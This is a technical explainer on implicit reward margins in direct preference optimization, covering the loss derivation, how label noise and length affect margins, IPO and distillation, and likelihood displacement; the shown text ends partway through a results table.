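# What the distribution of implicit reward margins reveals in direct preference optimization

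## What an implicit reward margin is and how it is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

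As a by-product, DPO yields an implicit reward margin for every pair, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Training software reports the average margin every few steps, and researchers have also examined the margins of single pairs for signs of overfitting, wrong labels and neglected kinds of data. How much researchers can learn from a margin depends on how it is calculated. It is relative to a starting model, scales with one of DPO's settings, and adds up over the words of a response.

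### From preference pairs to the loss

A preference label records which response won and leaves out by how much. To get a graded quantity from such labels, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The model assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that only the difference between two rewards matters for the outcome:

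P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

RLHF takes an estimate of r and trains the language model, which the field calls the policy and writes π, to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the frozen copy from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. β sets how strongly that drift is penalized, so a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The reference model is usually already fine-tuned on example answers. For a dialogue dataset that came without such a model, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

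This maximisation has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied up or down according to its reward. Z(x) then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. The trouble is that Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

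r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, which both responses in a pair share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference. Computing the difference requires only four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each of the two models.

The part without Z(x) is the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The implicit reward margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss on a pair is

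loss = −log σ(m)

averaged over the dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood: σ(m) is the probability that the policy, read as a Bradley–Terry model, assigns to the label in the data.

Dropping the prompt term loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that among all reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives the converse, that any policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, which recovers the reward behind the policy up to a prompt-only shift. An implicit reward of −1 on one prompt and −3 on another does not show that the first response is better, since the dropped prompt terms may differ. The margin is more meaningful because it is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt term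 cancels.

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which training pushes the model, also depends on the margin. For one pair it is

−β × σ(−m) × (gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected))

The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight on the pair, and it shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
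|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs with negative margins therefore carry the most weight, whether they are hard, unusual or mislabelled. Pairs with large positive margins carry little, but their weight never reaches zero, so nothing in the loss stops a margin from growing. Rafailov and colleagues considered the weight essential. They tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight, and on summarisation prompts the model produced long strings of one repeated word.

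### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, and both give the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected response −120. Both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Every pair in the dataset starts with the same rewards, margin, loss and weight, however good or bad its responses are.

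After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −110 and the rejected response −150. The implicit rewards follow:

- chosen: 0.1 × (−110 − (−100)) = −1
- rejected: 0.1 × (−150 − (−120)) = −3
- margin: −1 − (−3) = 2

The loss has fallen to about 0.127 and the weight to about 0.119, which is a good result by the measure that DPO optimises. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less probable than it was, and the rejected one about ten trillion times less probable. The margin is positive only because the rejected response fell further. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, describes pushing down rejected responses as the typical way DPO widens the gap. A positive margin alone is therefore not evidence that the model has become more likely to write the chosen response.

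The example also shows how much the size of a margin depends on β. The raw difference between the two log-ratios is 20, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 2. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses separate symbols for these two quantities, which other papers often blur. With the same four log-probabilities, β = 0.5 would give a margin of 10 and a loss of almost zero, while β = 0.01 would give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A margin of 2 therefore corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 20 at their default setting but only 4 in their summarisation runs. Margins from two training runs are comparable only if β was the same or the reader divides it out.

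The margin also depends on the choice of reference model. Hugging Face's tool uses the policy as it stood before DPO unless the user names another model. An option, off by default, blends the current policy into the reference model every 512 steps. This moves the margin's zero point during training, so a margin from late in the run no longer measures the distance from the original model.

### What training software records, and what an average hides

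TRL, the library that includes Hugging Face's tool, logs four quantities derived from the implicit reward: the mean for chosen responses, the mean for rejected responses, the mean margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Thinking Machines' guide to its training service, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, lists nearly the same quantities and likewise suggests starting at β = 0.1. Tracking the two mean rewards separately is useful because it shows when the margin is rising while the chosen reward falls below zero, as in the worked example. All of these metrics are averages or proportions, so they don't show the full distribution of margins.

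Two invented datasets show how different distributions can have the same mean margin and accuracy. In the first, 90% of pairs have a margin of 2.5 and 10% have a margin of −2.5. In the second, 10% have a margin of −0.5, 80% have a margin of 1 and 10% have a margin of 12.5. Both have a mean margin of 2 and an accuracy of 90%, so logs of those two metrics would look identical. But the policy has moved firmly against the label on a tenth of the pairs in the first dataset, while in the second it disagrees only mildly and a tenth of the pairs supply more than 60% of the total margin. Quantiles would distinguish the two, since the 5th percentile is −2.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second, and the 95th is 2.5 in the first and 12.5 in the second.

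The share of negative margins is one minus the accuracy, but someone looking for bad labels also needs to know how negative the margins are and which pairs they belong to. A histogram at the end of training doesn't show how each pair's margin changed during the run. A pair that reached a margin of 1 in the first hundred steps and stayed there looks the same as one that was below zero for most of the run before rising to 1. Telling them apart requires recording each pair's margin throughout training.

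Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, kept records of roughly this kind. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, for five passes over a dialogue dataset and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. They sorted the pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model gave the chosen response the higher probability and whether the current policy did. Margins rose steadily in every group except the pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly and the policy had come to rank incorrectly. An average over all 1,000 pairs would have hidden this exception. Keeping such records takes little extra compute, because the software already computes every pair's margin to get the loss, but standard logs keep only the average.

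### Training margins, held-out margins and external margins

The formula is the same for every pair, but how to interpret the margin depends on whether the model trained on that pair. A training margin is measured on a pair in the training set, and a high value may reflect a general preference the model has learned or only memorization of that pair. A held-out margin is measured on a pair the model did not train on, so a high value cannot come from memorizing it.

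The training software computes a batch's margins before it applies the update, so during the first pass through the data the logged training margins belong to pairs that the policy has not yet trained on (leaving duplicates aside). From the second pass onwards they belong to pairs it has seen. TRL makes three passes by default and runs no evaluation on separate data unless the user asks for it. A rise in the mean margin at the start of the second pass could therefore be memorisation, and the default log contains no margins on separate data to check this against. To get a held-out margin for every pair in a training set, a researcher has to split the data and train several models, each with a different part left out.

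An external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives to the two responses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) defines both kinds of margin and calls the external one explicit. *Less is More* (2025) compares the two kinds on the same data and concludes that a selection method should combine several sources of margin, because a single one is not robust enough. (Its implicit reward leaves out β, so its values are raw log-ratio differences.) An external margin stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas an implicit margin starts at zero and reflects the training so far. A low implicit margin can mean that the two responses are about equally good, that training has barely begun, or that the pair is hard for the policy to fit. The last two explanations don't apply to an external margin, but it is subject to the reward model's errors.

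### Implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

The accuracy in a DPO log is the implicit reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. It is easily mistaken for ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

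Suppose the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly, with a log-probability of −120 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one. Training moves these to −115 and −110. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.5, so the pair counts as a success for implicit reward accuracy, even though the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues showed that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the margin has to reach βc for the policy to rank the pair correctly. Here c is 20, so the margin has to reach 2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.127 or less. A pair with c = 50 would need a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.007. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any positive margin preserves that ranking.

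Chen and colleagues found that the two accuracies can differ widely. Even at the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. They replicated this result with three models and three random seeds each, on a single dataset. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a finished public model, had a ranking accuracy of 42% on one validation set, or 54% after correction for length. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical measure because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality, though, and a model that ranks pairs perfectly may still write poorly.

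### Why length enters the margin

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The implicit reward is therefore also a sum, with one log-ratio per token. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes the margin as the difference between two such sums and argues that the reward of a chosen response is overestimated when it is much longer than the rejected one and underestimated when it is much shorter. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. With β = 0.1, a chosen response of 400 tokens has an implicit reward of 2 and a rejected one of 100 tokens has 0.5. The margin of 1.5 comes entirely from the difference in length.

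Whether this happens on a given dataset has to be tested. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) regressed the implicit reward on response length and found little or no correlation for responses from the preference data. For responses the trained policy wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward. The concern is therefore weaker for margins on pairs from the original dataset than for margins on newly generated responses.

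One remedy is to divide each sum by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, does so for the reason just given and sets β = 5. For a 50-token response, this gives the same implicit reward as the undivided sum with β = 0.1, and for a 500-token response, the same as β = 0.01. TRL offers a length-normalised loss as an option. It also cuts off sequences at 1,024 tokens by default, so the margin of a very long pair may cover only the beginning of each response.

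### Datasets and benchmark

Much of the research on margins draws on a few public datasets.

The UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Most DPO work uses a paired version, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one, which gives about 61,100 training pairs. Because the rejected response is picked at random, the gap in quality varies a good deal from pair to pair.

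*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers compared two replies by an assistant. The dataset has separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) introduced TL;DR, a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

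Many papers evaluate the finished model with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the model's answer. The judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then predicts the win rate with that difference set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

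## Theory: how large margins should be and why they can grow without limit

σ(m) is the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response, so each pair has an ideal margin m that depends on how strongly people prefer one response to the other. If annotators disagree about a pair, a model that gives one response a 99.9% chance of winning overstates their agreement. Ordinary preference data have too few labels per pair to reveal the ideal margin. On such data, the DPO loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin rises, so the margin that minimises it is infinite.

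### The ideal margin for one pair

Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let p be the chance that an annotator prefers A. Since the label can go either way, the margin here is always the implicit reward of A minus that of B, whichever one the annotator chose. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed order of this kind for the same reason. A vote for A gives a loss of −log σ(m) and a vote for B gives −log σ(−m), so the expected loss is

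L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work through the minimisation. The derivative is σ(m) − p, which is negative while the predicted probability is below p and positive once it is above. The second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is always positive, so there is exactly one minimum, at σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives

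m* = log(p / (1 − p))

The ideal margin m is the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the chosen response is preferred. It is 0 for an even split, 2.20 for p = 0.9 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. β affects only the log-ratio difference the policy needs to reach that margin, which is m/β.

When β is low, reaching the ideal margin for even a modest majority requires a very large change in the policy. If seven of ten annotators prefer A to B, then p = 0.7 and the ideal margin is log(7/3), or 0.85. At β = 0.1, that margin requires a log-ratio difference of 8.5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which makes the odds of the policy writing A rather than B about 4,800 times what they were under the reference model. At β = 0.5, it requires 1.7 nats, and the odds rise about fivefold.

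At a margin of 0.85, each of the seven votes for A has a gradient weight of 0.3 and each of the three votes for B has a weight of 0.7. Seven times 0.3 equals three times 0.7, so the opposing gradients cancel and the margin stops changing. The average loss at this point is 0.611, the lowest any model can reach on these ten votes, though it is not far below the 0.693 of an untrained model.

### One label per pair

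Most preference datasets have one label per pair. The observed share of votes for the chosen response is then 100%, so the margin that fits the label is log(1/0), which is infinite. With no opposing votes to balance it, the gradient from that pair always pushes toward a larger margin.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) explained what this means for β in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their example is a pair with a true preference of 80%, which has an ideal margin of 1.39. Even so, a small number of labels can easily be unanimous. Three independent annotators would all agree 52% of the time, and with only one annotator, the labels are always unanimous.

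Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio difference is the reward difference divided by β, so a higher β normally makes the log-ratio difference smaller. But if the reward difference is infinite, dividing it by any finite β leaves it infinite, and the rejected response ends up with probability zero. In that case, β doesn't affect the policy that training would eventually reach.

Azar and colleagues confirmed this on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of β, with ten random seeds each. DPO's policy converged on the top-ranked response at every value of β. In real data, they expect to see more of the reverse case, in which DPO drives the probability of a response that has never won a comparison to zero, even if the response took part in only one.

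They also object to the log-odds scale itself. Going from 50% to 70% agreement raises the ideal margin by 0.85, and so does going from 99% to about 99.6%. Both improvements count equally in the objective, although the second hardly matters to anyone using the model.

RLHF starts from the same labels, and the ideal scores for its reward model are also infinite. But in practice, developers regularise the reward model, and it underfits. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has an effect when the policy trains on them. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

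### IPO and its finite target

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. With h for the log-ratio difference, m/β, the loss on a pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is zero when h reaches 1/(2β) and rises again beyond that. This target is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. Multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5 for any β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the difference between DPO and IPO to their objectives, since DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can outweigh the KL term, whereas IPO maximises a preference probability, which cannot exceed one.

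With IPO, β again affects the optimal policy. Azar and colleagues consider a case where the reference model is equally likely to write response A or response B, and everyone prefers A. The optimal IPO policy writes A with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. The optimal DPO policy writes A 100% of the time at all three values of β.

If a pair has many labels, minimising the expected IPO loss gives a margin of p − 1/2. The seven-to-three pair would settle at 0.2, and no pair could settle above 0.5. But with one label per pair, every pair has the same target of 0.5, which is the ideal DPO margin for a preference of 62%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that this target is too high for pairs of nearly equal quality and too low for clear-cut ones. The shared target also makes the margins less informative, because after IPO training has converged on single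 labels, a pair with p = 0.95 and one with p = 0.55 would both have a margin of 0.5.

The target may also be too small to correct the reference model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that IPO moves the policy's log-ratio between the two responses to a fixed distance from the reference model's. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one's, a target of 5 nats leaves the ranking wrong. Reversing it would require β below 0.025.

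A finite optimal margin doesn't guarantee a better model. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over TL;DR and Anthropic HH after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. They had GPT-5.1 compare IPO's responses with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. Across the six settings, IPO won between 10% and 18% of the comparisons and lost between 23% and 52%, with the rest tied. Margins have little time to grow too large in a single pass, so IPO's low target may have done more harm than good. Later loss functions cap the margin in other ways or set a separate target for each pair.

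### Degenerate optima and reward model distillation

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a policy with an infinite margin need not always write the chosen response. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response, so it can fit each pair without affecting the others. The log-ratio difference then tends to infinity on every training pair for any β above zero, although β can slow its growth.

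They also describe the full set of policies that minimise the loss in this setting. It contains every policy that gives the rejected responses a total probability of zero and each chosen response a probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

A small example shows how little the margin constrains the policy. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, one chosen, one rejected and one absent from the data, and that all three are equally likely under the reference model. Compare two policies at β = 0.1:

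| | Probability of chosen | Probability of rejected | Probability of the third | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | nearly 1 | 10⁻⁴⁷ | nearly 0 | 10.8 |
| Policy 2 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.999 | 10.8 |

The two policies have the same margins and losses, but Policy 1 almost always writes the chosen response, while Policy 2 writes it once in a thousand attempts. The DPO loss is the same whether the third response is excellent or gibberish.

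Fisch and colleagues propose to give every pair a finite target taken from a separate reward model, a method they call distillation. They first train the reward model on the preference data and then train the policy with the loss

loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²

where r is the reward model's score and m is the implicit reward margin of y₁ over y₂. The external margin thus becomes the target for the implicit one. Since the scores are finite, so is the target, and it can differ from pair to pair, unlike IPO's. The loss needs no preference labels of its own, so it works on any pair of responses that the reward model can score. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward model.

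The targets can be wrong if the reward model is inaccurate, so Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different proportions of pairs in which the longer response won. For each batch, the policy trains towards whichever reward model its margins already match best, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Another variant, pessimistic DPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds only this penalty. In a simplified analysis with one pair, the penalty alone makes the optimal margin finite.

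They tested the methods on TL;DR with a deliberate length bias. An "oracle" reward model, trained on the human labels, relabelled all the pairs and later scored the trained policies' summaries. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. When that share was 50% or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When it was above 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best.

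On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the gains were small. The ensemble method's answers beat those of the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The ensemble method won 49.7% of its direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

These results support distillation more than they support the idea that infinite margins caused the damage. IPO and pessimistic DPO also have finite optima, yet IPO did worse than distillation on the biased data, and pessimistic DPO showed no advantage over distillation. Distillation seems to have helped because the reward model's scores contain information about how large each margin should be. The tests also did not measure whether the DPO runs had reached extreme margins before they stopped.

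### How label flips shift the ideal margin

The ideal margin depends on the labels that annotators record, and these can differ from what people actually prefer. Suppose that a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random. An annotator's label then favours A with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Qu and colleagues, who also allow different flip rates in the two directions, show that the DPO optimum moves from log(p/(1 − p)) to log(q/(1 − q)). Take a pair with p = 0.95. Without flips its ideal margin is 2.94. With 20% flips, q is 0.77 and the margin that minimises the loss is 1.21. The effect is largest for the clearest preferences:

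| True preference p | Ideal margin, no flips | Share of labels for A with 20% flips | Loss-minimising margin with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.620 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.680 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.770 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.800 | 1.39 |

Label flips at rate ε limit the ideal margin to log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.41 at 40%. They also shrink the differences between ideal margins. Pairs with p = 0.95 and p = 0.99 have ideal margins that differ by 1.65 without flips but by only 0.14 at a 20% flip rate, so margins become a poor guide to which of two strong preferences is stronger.

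A margin of 1.21 could therefore come from a pair on which 95% of people agree but a fifth of the labels are wrong, or from one on which 77% agree and all the labels are correct. Collecting more labels in the same way would not distinguish the two cases, because both would approach a split of 77 to 23. Distinguishing them would take outside evidence, such as a more careful second round of annotation or a known error rate.

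A flip rate of 20% is realistic. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise levels of 20–40% in preference data, from both human and AI annotators. But *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect labels, so these figures mix genuine disagreement with error, as the margin does.

The calculation also assumes that the model responds to the *average* label for a pair. If the dataset has only one label per pair, a model that can fit every pair separately would drive the margin of a flipped pair to infinity in favour of the wrong response. Measured as chosen minus rejected, that margin would look like the margin of a correctly labelled pair. Whether flips can be detected in the distribution therefore depends on how far the model treats similar pairs alike and on when training stops.

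### Where the assumptions fail

The log-odds formula for a single pair follows from the DPO loss alone. The Bradley–Terry model matters when a response appears in several pairs, because it gives each response one score, so the margins must be consistent with each other. In one of Azar and colleagues' test cases, the first response beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The ideal margins for this cycle would be 4.60, 1.10 and 1.10. But margins around a cycle always sum to zero, because each response's implicit reward is added once and subtracted once, so no policy can reach all three values. This conflict doesn't arise when each response appears in only one pair.

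The argument for infinite margins also assumes that the model has enough capacity to fit every label. Fisch and colleagues consider this close to reality, since models have billions of parameters and datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. Even with enough capacity, though, the margins don't change independently during training, because the pairs share parameters and an update made for one pair changes the margins of others.

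Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derived how this works in a simplified model with one-token responses and training confined to the last layer. The margin of pair j changes at a rate proportional to

Σᵢ β² × σ(−mᵢ) × (response match of i and j) × (prompt similarity of i and j)

where the sum runs over all training pairs and σ(−mᵢ) is the usual gradient weight. The response match is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, −2 if the two are swapped, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. Prompt similarity is the inner product of the model's internal representations of the two prompts. The same formula, with a new pair in place of j, gives the movement of a held-out margin, which is how a model can come to prefer the right response on a pair it has never trained on.

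When similar pairs share parameters, their single labels can act like repeated labels on one pair. Imagine ten pairs with the same two responses and with prompts that the model represents identically. Seven have one label and three have the opposite one. The model cannot fit them separately, so it converges as it would if ten annotators had labelled one pair, with a margin of 0.85 on the seven pairs and −0.85 on the other three. If the representations differ even slightly, a model with enough capacity can eventually fit all ten, and every margin grows without limit. Before that happens, the parameters move fastest in the direction that the pairs have in common, because many pairs contribute to it. During this stage, a pair with a flipped label can have a low or negative margin if the data contains many similar pairs, but so can a correctly labelled pair that conflicts with most of its neighbours.

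The remaining assumption is that training runs to convergence, but in practice it doesn't. For a single pair trained by plain gradient descent, the margin m grows at a rate roughly proportional to σ(−m). Once the margin is past about 3, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. A run of one to three passes therefore stops at finite margins, whose size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the data. Im and Li analyze this situation and give conditions under which all training margins, and most margins on new pairs, become positive while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

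Stopping early can make margins more accurate as well as keep them finite. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a linear model with more parameters than data points and noisy labels, trained with the same logistic loss that DPO applies to margins. If gradient descent continues indefinitely, the weights grow without bound and the expected loss on new data becomes infinite, but if it stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. In DPO, held-out margins would then approach their ideal values even though each pair had only one label. The proofs assume normally distributed features and a correctly specified linear model, so they are only an analogy for language models.

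The right stopping time in these proofs depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows in advance. A single stopping time also may not suit every pair. In a simplified model based only on word counts, Fisch and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen response falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves the policy underfitted on pairs with more distinct responses.

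## Theory and tests: how a margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that annotators chose. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, was trained for 1,000 passes over 100 Anthropic HH pairs. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while the average for the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6 nats, so the mean margin grew even though the typical chosen response became more than 10²⁶ times less probable.

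Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the mean log-probability of the chosen responses. The term also applies to a single pair whose chosen response becomes less likely. Since a model's probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain whatever probability the pair loses, and the effect on the model depends on which responses gain it.

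### Three ways to reach the same margin

Three quite different changes in the policy can produce the same margin, and so the same loss, as shown here for β = 0.1:

| Pattern | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Both down | −10 | −30 | 2 |
| Both up | +30 | +10 | 2 |

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chosen and rejected log-probabilities on TL;DR rose and fell together from step to step. The two log-probabilities ended higher in one run and lower in another, while the margin grew in both runs.

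How much this matters depends on the data. If the rejected responses are unsafe, a rise in both probabilities makes the model more likely to write them. If the chosen responses are correct solutions or a stronger model's answers, a fall in both works against the purpose of training. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, as in the original RLHF procedure, Yuan and colleagues consider it unclear whether either probability should rise or fall.

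### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues traced the joint movement to the way a single update acts on two responses. Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ that of the rejected one. A training step on the pair moves the parameters in the direction g₊ − g₋, by an amount C that combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight σ(−m). To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

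chosen: C × (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)

rejected: C × (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

The inner product g₊·g₋ is large when the parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. It appears in both lines, so neither response's probability changes independently of the other's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × ‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative. A small step on a pair therefore never reduces its margin, whether the two probabilities rise or fall.

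The chosen response gains probability only if the inner product is below ‖g₊‖², and the rejected response loses probability only if it is below ‖g₋‖². Some invented values show how the three patterns arise:

| ‖g₊‖² | ‖g₋‖² | g₊·g₋ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3C | −8C | +11C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C | +3C |

When the inner product is large, the response with the larger gradient determines whether both become more or less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which explains why both often become less likely. They also showed, in simplified models, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens.

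Preference data contain many such pairs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which both answers say, in almost the same words, that Dan got a coke out of the cooler. With Llama 3-8B before DPO, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A positive inner product slows the rise in the chosen response's probability, but the probability falls only if the inner product exceeds ‖g₊‖². So at that stage, a step on a pair could have lowered the probability of its own chosen response for at most 71.4% of the pairs.

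### Where the probability goes: "No" and "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a very simple setting, with one prompt and responses of a single token. Their prompts came from the Persona dataset, in which each prompt is a statement and the model replies whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred replies for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over the ten runs:

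| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
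| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

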